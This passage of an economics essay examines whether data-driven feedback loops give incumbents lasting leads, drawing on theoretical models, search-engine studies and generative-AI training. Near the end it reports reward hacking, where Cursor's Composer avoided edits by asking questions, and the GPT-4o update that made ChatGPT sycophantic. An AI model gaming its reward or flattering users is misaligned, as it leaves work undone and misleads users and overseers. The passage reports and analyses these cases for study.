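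The model only partly supports the claim that a lead widens with each refinement cycle. In the example, the incumbent's lead never widens because the incumbent has already reached the ceiling. If the incumbent had started at 10, its lead would have grown to 30 within two periods and then stopped growing. After that, the lead would last only because the entrant has no customers to learn from.

The model also assumes that everyone knows both learning curves in advance. Real investors have to guess how long an entrant will take to learn, and those who overestimate it may refuse to fund an entrant that would have won.

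Accuracy scores can be misleading because f measures value to customers. Hagiu and Wright give the example of Mobileye, which makes systems that warn drivers of collisions. A moderate amount of driving data may bring such a system to 90% accuracy, but reaching 99.99% takes far more. The accuracy curve flattens early, yet the final gains can be worth the most because lives depend on them. Customers may get almost no value from the learning until it is nearly complete.

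When data adds little to a product's value at first and much more later, new technology can help either the leader or the follower. Technology that brings both firms closer to the point where value starts to rise helps the leader, because its extra data makes its product more valuable sooner. Once value is rising for both firms, technology that moves them closer to the point where it levels off helps the follower. A better base model that adds the same value to both products at every stage doesn't change the leader's advantage.

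### When the product learns about one customer

Hagiu and Wright find that when each product learns only about the individual customer, as a thermostat does, the entrant needs exactly the same advantage as before, 5.6 in the example. But the incumbent earns much less from its lead.

Suppose an entrant's standalone product is only as good as the incumbent's, so the entrant loses. With across-user learning, a single customer who switched to the entrant would be stuck with an untrained product, because one person's data barely improves it. The incumbent can charge 30 above cost in every period, which has a present value of 300. With within-user learning, the same customer could train the entrant's product alone in three periods, giving up 30, then 20, then 10. Those losses have a present value of 56.1, and the incumbent cannot take more than that from the customer in total.

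The switching cost grows with use, as investors argue. In the example, it is 27.1 after one period with the incumbent, 46.1 after two, and 56.1 after three or more.

This result depends on customers looking ahead. If they think only about the current period, the incumbent can again charge 30 every time. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, suggests that users may be short-sighted about products that learn, because they don't see the learning happen. His example of within-user learning is a company's own version of a language model, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, which improves as employees use it. A buyer who foresaw the cost of switching to a competitor could demand a discount at the start.

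Free products are also less of a problem for the entrant when customers look ahead. With within-user learning, the advantage the entrant needs stays at 5.6 even when both prices are zero, because these customers will use a worse product for three periods to have a better one afterwards.

Hagiu and Wright also identify two situations in which customers' expectations about each other matter a lot. In one, a cloud product improves while people are still using it, so today's customers benefit from each other's data. The entrant in the example then needs an advantage of 2.9 if everyone expects the others to make the choice that is best for customers as a group, and 5.6 if everyone expects the others to stay with the incumbent.

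A lead can also arise from users' beliefs when a product learns both from each user and across users. Someone who has spent a year teaching one search engine their habits loses that benefit if they switch, so they prefer the engine they expect other people to improve. Even if both products are free and neither firm has any data yet, the belief that one firm will win can make it win. To overcome that belief, the other firm needs an advantage roughly equal to the smaller of the two learning benefits. If either benefit is zero, any advantage is enough. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably profits from this in search, although switching to Bing costs nothing.

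### When some customers stay with the weaker firm

In Hagiu and Wright's model, the losing firm has no customers. Real customers have different tastes, so an inferior product usually keeps some of them. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, analysed two firms that sell to a series of buyers whose preferences the firms cannot predict. In their model, learning lowers production costs instead of raising quality. An aircraft manufacturer's costs fall in this way as it gets better at building planes.

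Cabral and Riordan (1994) define two ways in which a lead can reinforce itself. Under increasing dominance, the leader is more likely than its rival to win the next sale. Under increasing increasing dominance, the leader's chance of winning also rises with the size of its lead, which is close to what people mean by a flywheel. They prove that both hold if firms care very little about the future or care about it almost as much as the present. If firms' concern for the future falls between these extremes, neither is guaranteed, and they construct examples in which neither holds.

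When the stronger property does hold, the firms are worse off than if neither could learn, although society is better off. Getting ahead is so valuable that both firms cut prices to do it, and they lose more from the price cuts than they gain from learning. Barney's point about the cost of building an asset applies here. Hagiu and Wright find a better outcome for the winner if the two learning curves are identical and one firm's standalone product is better from the start, because learning then extends the winner's lead. If the curves differ and the contest is close, the prospect of learning can again reduce the firms' combined profits.

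Increasing dominance concerns the leader's chance of winning the next sale and does not make its lead permanent. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) explain in *Competing with Big Data* that costs in Cabral and Riordan's model cannot fall below some minimum. The leader reaches that minimum first and stops improving. The follower always finds a few buyers who prefer its product, so it gets there too, and from then on the firms share the market equally. In the earlier example, a follower that kept a tenth of the market would reach the ceiling in about thirty periods, against three for a firm with every customer. A temporary lead of that length may still be worth a lot of money.

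Prüfer and Schottmüller's own model leads to monopoly. Its prices are fixed, and each firm earns money in proportion to its users, as a website funded by advertising does. The firms take turns investing in quality, and users move towards the better product. Data makes improvement cheaper. To raise quality by x, a firm pays

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is its share of the market in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to innovate and α how much user data matters. If α is 0.4, a firm with three quarters of the market pays an extra 0.1 for each unit of quality, while its rival pays an extra 0.3.

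Improving therefore costs the leader less, so it invests more and attracts more users, which lowers the cost of its next improvement. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that for almost any initial difference in quality, one firm ends up dominating the market. If α is 0.4, γ is 1, and the firms compete for thirty periods, both can keep some customers throughout only if the initial difference falls within a band covering less than 7% of the possible range. Over sixty periods, the band shrinks to less than 0.5%.

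Prüfer and Schottmüller get this result because quality in their model has no ceiling, so the leader always has something useful left to learn and the follower never catches up. They say that with a ceiling the smaller firm would catch up, as long as some customers preferred its product however far behind it fell. Whether their model or Cabral and Riordan's fits a given market depends largely on whether the learning curve in that market flattens, which researchers have tried to measure for search engines.

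Another assumption, which gets less attention, is that a firm's costs depend only on its market share in the previous period. Prüfer and Schottmüller assume this to keep the mathematics manageable. In their model, only the leader's current traffic protects it, and ten years of stored logs would add nothing. The model supports the idea that having many users today makes it easier to keep them, but it is not evidence that an accumulated archive is valuable.

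In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, the weaker firm stops investing after the market tips because the leader could match any improvement at lower cost. The leader then has little reason to invest either. It keeps collecting data as a monopolist, but the data is mainly useful for deterring rivals from returning. So although this model predicts the most durable lead, the gap stops widening once the rival has given up. Prüfer and Schottmüller propose making firms share user data, partly because they expect so little innovation from a monopolist.

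An entrant in this market cannot offer a discount. It has to win more than half the users immediately after its first investment, unless it is much better at innovating than the incumbent. Even an entrant with better technology may fail or decide not to try. One solution is for the incumbent to buy the entrant and combine the entrant's technology with its own data, which improves the product but leaves no competition.

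### When firms forget

In all the models so far, a firm keeps what it has learned. If data goes stale, the lead should shrink faster. Prüfer and Schottmüller tested a version of their model in which quality decays by a fixed proportion each period. With the same values for α and γ, their proof that the market tips still holds if products lose no more than about 9% of their quality per period. Above that rate the proof no longer applies, and the follower may survive.

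Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2007), in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*, added forgetting to a model like Cabral and Riordan's. In each period a firm gains a unit of know-how if it makes a sale, and may lose a unit, for instance because a skilled worker leaves. A firm with more know-how is more likely to lose some. They compare competing under these conditions to running down an escalator that is moving up.

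If firms lose know-how slowly, one firm may get ahead but cannot stay ahead. If they lose it very quickly, neither firm invests in learning and no lead appears. At intermediate rates, one firm can get ahead and stay ahead, sometimes with nearly the whole market. Each sale the leader wins replaces know-how it would otherwise have lost, while the rival continues to lose its own. The leader therefore has good reason to price low to win every sale, and the rival cannot keep up.

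With intermediate forgetting, the same market can also turn out in more than one way. For some settings, Besanko and colleagues found as many as nine equilibria, in each of which every firm's strategy is the best reply to the other's. If the firms expect that only one of them can survive, both cut prices sharply and one becomes dominant, but if they expect to coexist, neither cuts its price and they do coexist. In such a market, the learning curve and the speed of forgetting are not enough to predict whether a lead will last.

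These results come from many numerical cases and concern factory know-how. But a company whose usage data loses value over months faces a similar problem, because it too has to keep making sales just to stay where it is.

### Is it the data or the reputation?

An incumbent that has served customers for years usually has both a good reputation and a lot of data, and it is hard to tell from outside which one protects it. In *Competing Bandits*, Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) used computer simulations to separate the effects of the two.

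Two firms each choose among ten options, such as ten ways of ordering search results, without knowing how often each one satisfies users. A firm learns about an option only by trying it on a user, which makes this a multi-armed bandit problem. Users arrive one at a time and go to the firm with the better reputation, measured as the average satisfaction of its last 100 users. Neither firm charges users.

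The study compares three learning methods. A greedy firm always uses the option that looks best so far. A second type picks a random option 5% of the time. An adaptive firm experiments a lot at first and then concentrates on the options that do well. The adaptive firm gives users the best results if it works alone for long enough.

In one set of simulations, the incumbent served 200 users alone before the firms competed for 2,000 more. When both firms were adaptive, the entrant won 0.3% of those 2,000 users. The head start gave the incumbent both data and a reputation, and either one alone was almost enough to shut the entrant out. The entrant won 1% when the incumbent kept only its data from the first 200 users, and 2% when it kept only its reputation from them. Firms with the same method and no head start would have split the market equally on average.

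The balance shifted toward data when the entrant was greedy and the incumbent adaptive. The entrant got 15% of the users if the incumbent kept only its data and 34% if it kept only its reputation. When both firms were greedy, the two advantages were about equal. Aridor and colleagues think the difference arises because an adaptive incumbent experiments before users have a competitor to switch to, and so collects better data from the same number of people. A company with a long usage history may have learned little from it if it only showed users what it already thought was best.

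Firms that compete from the first day cannot experiment so freely. In the same setting, an adaptive firm facing a greedy one got only 31% of the users, because its early experiments annoyed people and they left. The outcome was settled after 68 users on average. The firm that fell behind had fewer users to learn from, so it fell further behind and lost nearly everyone else, which the researchers call a death spiral.

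This also depends on how strictly users follow reputation. When one user in ten chose a firm at random, the adaptive firm's share rose to 43% after 2,000 users and 76% after 10,000. Without those random users, its share stayed at about 30% however long the contest lasted. As in Cabral and Riordan's model, a small but steady supply of customers was enough for the trailing firm to catch up, and here the better learner also overtook its rival.

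The simulated world is very simple, in that the best option never changes and users react to the slightest difference in reputation. Aridor and colleagues note that firms that can set prices might compensate early users for the experiments and avoid the death spiral, much as the entrant does in Hagiu and Wright's model.

### Learning from someone else's customers

All of these models assume that a firm learns only from its own customers, unless a law forces its rival to share data. This assumption is the most likely to fail, because an entrant can buy data. Hagiu points out that public datasets and open models also make it harder to build an unassailable position. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing power can reproduce much of an incumbent's accumulated advantage, so the advantage lasts only where it is hard to simulate.

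In the worked example, an entrant that bought or simulated enough data to start at 20 instead of 0 would need an advantage of 1.0 instead of 5.6, or 10 instead of 30 if products are free. Even data worse than the incumbent's can help this much if it lets the entrant skip the most expensive part of catching up.

The models also include only two firms. With three or more patient firms, Athey and Schmutzler find that other effects can work against the leader, so the two-firm results may overstate how easily a market tips.

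Aridor and colleagues raise a strong objection to relying on learning curves alone, whichever model one prefers. They argue that diminishing returns, which several economists cite as the reason data gives little protection, describe a firm learning in isolation. In a competitive market, a small difference in quality also determines who gets the next users, and therefore the next data. In their simulations, 200 early users were enough to tip a market of 2,000, although neither firm had more than ten options to learn about. A flat learning curve therefore protects an entrant only if it can attract enough users, or buy enough data, to reach the flat part.

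## How much does more interaction data improve a search engine?

Search engines have given economists some of their best measurements of a learning curve, because every search leaves evidence of whether it worked. If people who enter a query usually click the first link, the search engine probably put the right page at the top. Researchers therefore often measure quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

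The shape of the curve matters because Google has about 90% of the world search market and far more logs than anyone else. Google argues that returns to data diminish quickly, so its extra searches add little. Antitrust authorities argue that its scale keeps competitors out. A competitor can catch up with a modest number of users if the curve flattens early, as in Cabral and Riordan's model, but may never catch up if the curve rises without limit, as Prüfer and Schottmüller assume.

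Comparing popular queries with rare ones makes interaction data look more useful than it is, because popular queries tend to be easy. Almost everyone who searches for "facebook.com" clicks the first result, and they would do so even if the search engine had few logs.

### Measuring the curve at Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, avoided this problem by following individual queries from the start. Microsoft gave them internal logs from Bing, Google's largest rival. They took a random sample of 43,991 search terms that did not appear in Bing's logs between January 2021 and January 2022, and recorded every search for those terms over the next year. This let them compare the same term at different points, such as its tenth and thousandth searches.

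A second problem is that Bing's click-through rates drift down as a query ages, for reasons unrelated to the results. For example, when a news story breaks, the first people to search for it click through to read about it, while later searchers may only want to check a date and never click. The researchers therefore counted only the improvement that came from changes in ranking. They replaced each observed click-through rate with a prediction based only on which page Bing had ranked first, and measured how this prediction rose with the number of earlier searches. The method is valid if extra data affects clicks only through the results that Bing shows and their order.

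They fitted the curve

r = α + β(n^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

Here r is the click-through rate, n is the number of searches for the query so far, and α is the starting rate. β measures the benefit of more data, and θ measures how quickly that benefit diminishes. The curve is a straight line when θ is 0 and approaches the logarithm α + β ln n as θ approaches 1. Allcott and colleagues estimate β at 0.0056 and θ at 0.95, so the curve is nearly logarithmic.

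On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the data adds the same amount, in this case about 0.4 percentage points. Going from 10,000 searches to 20,000 helps only as much as going from 10 to 20. Allcott and colleagues calculate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

The researchers call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. The curve comes only from new queries, few of which ever become popular, so applying it to common queries requires extrapolation. It also leaves out what Bing learns about one query from similar ones, although a version that included such learning gave much the same results. Among the researchers, Allcott, Castillo and Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research, and Gentzkow has been a litigation consultant for Google and a member of a research network that Microsoft funds.

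### What a logarithmic curve does to a lead

If a leader has n_L searches and a follower has n_F, and both learn along the same logarithmic curve, the gap between them is

β ln n_L − β ln n_F = β ln(n_L / n_F)

The leader's advantage depends only on the ratio of its data to the follower's. A leader with eight times as much data is three doublings ahead, or about 1.2 percentage points. If both firms keep their market shares, their data grows in proportion, so even after ten more refinement cycles both search engines are better but the gap is still 1.2 points. To double the gap, the leader would need 64 times as much data as the follower.

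A lead gained by starting early behaves differently from one gained by having more users. Suppose an incumbent has collected logs for ten years when an entrant arrives with none. Assume also that old logs never lose their value, which favours the incumbent. The table shows the gap in percentage points, using Allcott and colleagues' value of β.

| Years since entry | Entrant has as many users as the incumbent | Entrant has an eighth as many users |
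|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Eventually | 0 | 1.2 |

The head start fades in both columns, leaving the gap due to the difference in users, which lasts as long as that difference does. A follower with a steady small share neither catches up nor falls further behind. It would catch up in Cabral and Riordan's model, but here the curve has no ceiling.

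These figures assume that the curve is exactly logarithmic. The fitted curve bends slightly less, so each doubling of data adds a little more than the last. If the fitted curve is right, the gap produced by an eightfold lead in data would widen very slowly, from 1.6 to 2.0 points as both firms' data on a query increased a hundredfold. But the margin of error for θ includes 1, at which the gap would not widen.

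So in search, the claim that the lead grows with each cycle holds mainly if the leader keeps taking users from the follower.

### Rare queries and a small search engine

Bing already has a great deal of data, so we can learn little from its logs about a search engine that is just starting. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, studied Cliqz, a small, privacy-focused German search engine. Cliqz let them vary its data while keeping its algorithm and index of web pages the same.

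The researchers used queries that a sample of German internet users entered on any search engine during one week of April 2020. They ranked the queries by popularity and divided them into five buckets. The most popular 0.2% of queries came up 72 times each on average and made up 11% of searches. The least popular 75% came up about once each and made up 56% of searches. Including the next least popular bucket, whose queries came up 1.2 times each on average, rare queries made up 74% of searches.

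Klein and colleagues drew 1,000 queries from each bucket, and Cliqz produced results for every query at 12 levels of data, from 100% of its click records down to 0.1%. They also collected Google's and Bing's results for the same queries. For 493 of the queries, two research assistants and several hundred online workers rated the top five results on a scale from 1 to 7 without knowing which search engine had produced them. The raters saw Cliqz's results at five of the 12 data levels.

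For popular queries, the quality of Cliqz's results rose until it had about 20% of its data, then levelled off at about the same quality as Google's and Bing's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz had all of its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones, while Cliqz's were far worse. A second measure, the overlap between Cliqz's top five results and Google's, showed the same pattern. Across all queries, raters put Google first, Bing second and Cliqz third, the same order as their market shares.

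According to the supplement, *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, Cliqz returned no results for 250 of the 493 rare queries when it had 1% of its data, and for 16 when it had all of it. Google and Bing always returned results. The researchers gave each empty page the lowest rating.

Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets and because a firm with fewer users would also have noisier data. But the way Cliqz removed data probably exaggerates how much rare queries gained between half the data and all of it. Cliqz multiplied each click count by the percentage of data it was keeping and rounded down, so a page with one click lost it at every level below 100%. A search engine with half as many users would lose only about half of its single-click records.

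Klein and colleagues also cannot say whether Cliqz would have matched Google if it had Google's data. One of them, Jens Prüfer, had already proposed with Schottmüller that search engines be made to share data. The researchers now describe sharing as necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient.

### Reconciling Bing and Cliqz

Klein and colleagues found that more data eventually stops improving results for popular queries, whereas Allcott and colleagues' curve for Bing never flattens. The two findings are compatible. On the Bing curve, going from 20% of the data to 100% adds only about 0.9 percentage points to the click-through rate. Klein and colleagues' raters, who scored the results of 50 popular queries on a seven-point scale, would be unlikely to notice that difference.

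The two studies measure different things for rare queries. The Bing curve starts at a query's first search and shows what further searches add, whereas much of Cliqz's trouble came from having no useful record of such queries. The first few records of a query help a lot because they let the search engine find a relevant page, while the thousandth adds almost nothing. A search engine's data can therefore be very valuable on average even when a little more would add little. Cliqz could not answer half the queries without 99% of its data, while Bing would gain 1.3 points from all of Google's.

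Whether a query counts as rare also depends on the size of the search engine. Allcott and colleagues found that 38.7% of Bing's searches were for queries that users entered fewer than 100 times in a year. The 74% in the Cliqz study refers to queries that came up about once a week in a much smaller population, and some of those are probably common on Google. An entrant therefore has a longer tail of rare queries than an incumbent, even if their users search for the same things.

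Studies that count searches but ignore how much a search engine knows about each user may also underestimate the advantage of scale. In *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, Schäfer and Sapi (2020) found from Yahoo search records that results for a keyword improve as more people search for it. The published version, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), adds that a search engine learns more from each search if it knows more about the person searching. An entrant whose users have short histories would then learn less from a million searches than an incumbent would.

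However, the Yahoo results do not suggest a much steeper curve. Allcott and colleagues report that going from one search to 5,000 raises the click-through rate by 3 to 5 points in Schäfer and Sapi's data, compared with the 6.1 points their own curve predicts. *The Effect of Big Data on Recommendation Quality* (Schäfer, Sapi and Lorincz, 2018), an earlier paper on Yahoo, also found some evidence that the quality of the algorithm matters alongside the data.

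### Google's scale in court

The antitrust case against Google gave American judges access to its internal documents, so they have examined its data in more detail than any economist. In 2024 the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, largely through contracts that made it the default search engine on browsers and phones. The court explained the importance of scale in its decision on remedies, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025).

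Users enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. NavBoost, one of Google's main ranking systems, uses 13 months of clicks and queries, and Bing would need more than 17.5 years to collect as many. Google also receives a far wider range of queries. In an analysis of 3.7 million different phrases searched for on Google or Bing in one week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

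On the Bing curve, the 17.5 years correspond to a difference of only about 1.6 percentage points, because Bing would need about 16 times as long as Google to collect the same data, which is four doublings. On mobile devices, Google has 94.9% of searches and Bing 1.3%, a ratio of 73, which would correspond to about 2.4 points if the same curve applied. But the ratio doesn't measure Google's advantage on phrases that Bing has never seen, and the 93% figure suggests that there are many of these.

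The court singled out long-tail, local and fresh queries as hard for small search engines. Long-tail queries are rare by definition. A local query such as "best restaurants near me" needs a different answer in each neighbourhood, so searches from another city are of little use. For fresh queries, old records can be misleading. People who type "us open" probably want golf in June and tennis in September. A search engine needs many recent searches to answer a fresh query well, so an entrant cannot make up for a lack of current users by buying an archive.

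The court described Google's position as a "dazzling flywheel of queries and quality" and said its rivals either stay where they are or enter a downward spiral. It also found that quality was not the only reason Google received so many queries. Half of all queries in the United States reached Google through its exclusive contracts, so Google bought part of its data lead. It paid $26 billion a year for default placement, according to Allcott and colleagues.

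Some of the court's evidence came from executives at Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, which stood to benefit if Google had to share its data, as the court partly ordered. Google's own documents are harder to dismiss. One describes the exchange with users as "the source of Google's magic". The court also relied on testimony that the point of diminishing returns is "far from established" and that data keeps some value beyond it, which is consistent with a logarithmic curve.

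The same decision contains strong evidence that technology can make up for volume. RankEmbed is a Google ranking model that uses deep learning to match queries to pages by meaning, even when they share few words. Google trained it on a hundredth of the data that its earlier ranking models needed, and it gave better results. It helped most with long-tail queries, where data is supposed to matter most. Bing has more than a hundredth of Google's data, so a lack of volume would not prevent it from training a similar model. However, Bing's logs would still cover fewer unusual phrases, and Google supplemented its own logs with scores from human raters.

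The court knew about the 1.3-point estimate and did not reject it. It accepted that Google's data might do little to improve a large search engine like Bing on desktop computers, where Bing and Google are of comparable quality. It expected larger gains on mobile devices, where Bing is far behind, and for smaller search engines.

### Do better results bring in users?

The flywheel also works only if people notice better results and switch because of them. Allcott and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with 2,354 desktop users in the United States, recruited in 2024 through the survey platform Prolific. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The main analysis covers the 1,461 who met the criteria and stayed for the full two months. At the start, 96% used Google for most of their searches.

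The researchers assigned the Google users at random to groups:

- A control group received no encouragement to change.
- The Active Choice group had to choose a default search engine and got help with the settings. Only 1.2% chose Bing.
- The Default Change group could earn $10 by using Bing for two days, and 81% accepted. After two months, Bing's share among those who accepted was still 46%. In an exit survey of people who had stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.
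- The Switch Bonus group received offers of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, after which they had to choose again. At $10, 58% switched, and a third of those kept Bing when the payments stopped.

Many Google users evidently underestimate Bing. In the exit survey, 66% of those who actively chose to keep Bing said it was better than they expected. Simply asking people to choose a search engine changes little, because most have never used the alternative.

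The extension reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people who had accepted $10, to test the effect of quality. They rated the results as less relevant, yet Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall was not statistically significant, though the true fall could be as large as 9 points. Google's internal experiments also indicated that a substantial drop in quality would not cost it much revenue.

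Allcott and colleagues then combined the experiment with the Bing curve in a model of the US desktop market, where Google's share against Bing is 88.9%:

| Simulated change | Google's share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Bing gets Google's click and query data | 88.9% |
| Users know both engines' quality, pay attention and can switch at no cost | 75.7% |
| The same, and Bing also gets Google's data | 75.6% |

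When the model lets a firm that gains users also gain data and improve, the effects of each policy on market share grow by only about 1%. This is the closest the study comes to measuring the whole feedback loop, which appears very weak because results improve only slightly with more data and few users respond to the improvement. Even if users respond to quality as strongly as the experiment allows, sharing data matters much less than what users know and which engine is the default.

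Data explains little of the difference in Google's share between browsers. In the model, Google has 98.7% of users on its own Chrome browser but only 22.4% on Microsoft's Edge, where Bing is the default, even though Bing has the same data in both cases. People who choose Edge may like Microsoft's products more than others do. In a simulation where Edge users actively chose a search engine, Google's share rose only to 33.8%, so many of them do seem to prefer Bing.

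These results qualify the simulations by Aridor and colleagues, in which a tiny difference in quality was enough to tip a market. Their simulated users reacted to every change in reputation, whereas most real searchers never compare search engines. This slows the feedback loop in which better results attract more users and more data, but it also makes it hard for new companies to compete, because a search engine that improves its results may gain almost no users. Google's lead can therefore last for years even if data isn't the main reason for it.

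Data may matter more in settings the experiment did not cover. It included only desktop browsers, and its participants were younger, better educated and more used to taking paid surveys than the average American. Bing is also already a good search engine, and users would probably react more strongly to one that returned an empty page for an unusual question, as Cliqz sometimes did.

### A different curve at Amazon

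Learning curves can have other shapes in other products. Amazon's sales forecasts, for example, improve with the square root of the length of a product's sales history. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) started from a theoretical prediction that forecast errors shrink in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√T, where N is the number of products and T is the number of periods each has been on sale. In Amazon's records, only T made much difference.

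A square-root curve is better for entrants than a logarithmic one. Suppose a forecast is off by 20% after one year of sales data, and the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the years of data. A shop with ten years of data would be off by 6.3%, and a new shop with one year by 20%. Nine years later, the older shop would be off by 4.6% and the newer one by 6.3%, so the gap would have shrunk from almost 14 points to less than two. The newer shop could reach that accuracy with fewer customers than its rival, if it sold enough of each product to forecast at all. Even at Amazon, a product listed for the first time would start with no sales history.

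## Does the cycle work in generative AI products?

Amazon can check a sales forecast against what customers buy. Feedback from users of generative AI is harder to interpret. A programmer may accept a suggested line and delete it a minute later, and someone who thanks a chatbot may have given up on it. Several companies train on this feedback anyway, and some have published before-and-after figures.

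### What live training has achieved

Tab, Cursor's feature for suggesting a programmer's next edit, has the simplest signal, because users either accept a suggestion or they don't. The model that Jackson and colleagues trained on these responses makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate is 28% higher. Programmers therefore get about the same amount of usable code with fewer interruptions, since the number of accepted suggestions barely changes (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if they used to accept 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487.

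Composer, the model for longer tasks, is harder to train this way. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, from people using the current version. It turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, runs its own tests and releases the result, all in about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints.

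GitHub's *The road to better completions* gives larger figures for a new Copilot model. Users accepted and kept 20% more suggested characters, and the acceptance rate rose by 12%. GitHub compared two whole models, so these figures reflect every change between them.

None of these results shows how much the gain would shrink with half as many users, which an entrant would want to know. But Cursor's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much traffic the cycle needs. A long coding task can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 100,000 tokens per task, the three billion tokens for one cycle would come from 30,000 tasks. A start-up whose users run that many tasks in a week could complete one cycle a week, while Cursor can complete four or five a day.

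Measuring the result takes a similar amount of traffic. If 60% of edits previously stayed in the code, detecting a relative rise of 2.28% would take about 20,000 edits in each group by a standard rule of thumb for A/B tests, or somewhat more because each programmer makes many edits. An entrant therefore needs a substantial number of users to begin, but far fewer than Cursor has. A smaller firm would improve more slowly, and how much that hurts it depends on how soon the gains from each cycle shrink.

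### Why reactions make poor labels

A thumbs-up on a long answer is less precise feedback than a click on a search result, because the click picks one link out of about ten while the thumbs-up covers every sentence, including the wrong ones. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that tries to use an unavailable tool, gets an error message and then makes hundreds of valid calls to other tools. The mistake barely changes the reward for the whole task, so training hardly corrects it. Jackson and his co-authors, however, expect feedback on long tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

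The company also has to choose which user reaction to reward. GitHub originally trained Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate and found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves almost no work. GitHub now also counts the characters that users keep.

Models also learn to exploit whatever the company rewards. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Training therefore pushed it to ask clarifying questions instead of making edits that looked risky, and its editing rate would have collapsed if engineers monitoring it had not changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training at least exposes such tricks. A model that cheats on a simulated task just gets a higher score, but real users complain when their work isn't done, and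 engineers can treat each complaint as a bug report.

That works only if users can see that something went wrong and are willing to say so. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when they can't or won't. He gave very small language models 30 tasks a day and retrained them every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. In one setting, the models shopped in a simulated online store, and the judge was a separate model that read simulated users' reactions. One version of this judge mistook polite resignation for approval, and three of the five models collapsed after the first night of training. A more careful judge kept four of five models close to the best achievable result for two weeks, but by day 60 they were no better than models that had judged their own work.

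In a second setting, simulated customers talked to a service agent but could not see whether it had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose for training were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. Real products use much larger models and add other checks, so they are unlikely to fail this badly. But the problem in the second setting would affect a company of any size, because users cannot report errors they don't know about.

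Much of the feedback users do give is useful only to them. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not shown that the first recipe was bad. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to sort complaints and corrections from real conversations, and it classified only 48% as reasons to change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. By this estimate, the rest could support only within-user learning. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of the model's decisions.

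### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had plenty of user ratings when an update to GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's model, made the chatbot too flattering. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company trains its models on many reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

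This can happen even if nobody means to reward flattery. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on ratings. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the honest answer gets the higher total, 0.76 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.64.

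OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive A/B results, a choice it later called wrong. The A/B test mostly measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward had trained the model to give answers people liked.

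Companies can predict such reactions accurately. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a preference model that predicted how often users would give a chatbot's answers a "love" reaction. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the changes seen in live use. The company can use these scores to block a version that people would like less. A similar check would probably have approved the GPT-4o update, since the people who tried it liked it.

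OpenAI said it would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily, add sycophancy tests, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. Collecting more ratings would only have given it a more precise measure of what people like in the moment. However, having so many users probably helped OpenAI notice the problem within two days.

### Experiments that isolate users' feedback

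Companies change many things between versions, so academic experiments show more clearly what user feedback contributes by itself. An early one, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), tested whether a model learns more from the content of a user's complaint than from knowing only whether the reaction was good or bad. The content helped on a benchmark of short questions, but not on longer and more complex ones.

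Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use the user's next message without attaching a score to it. They show the model the conversation twice, once as it was and once with that message included, and compare how likely the model finds each token of its original answer. Each token gets the score

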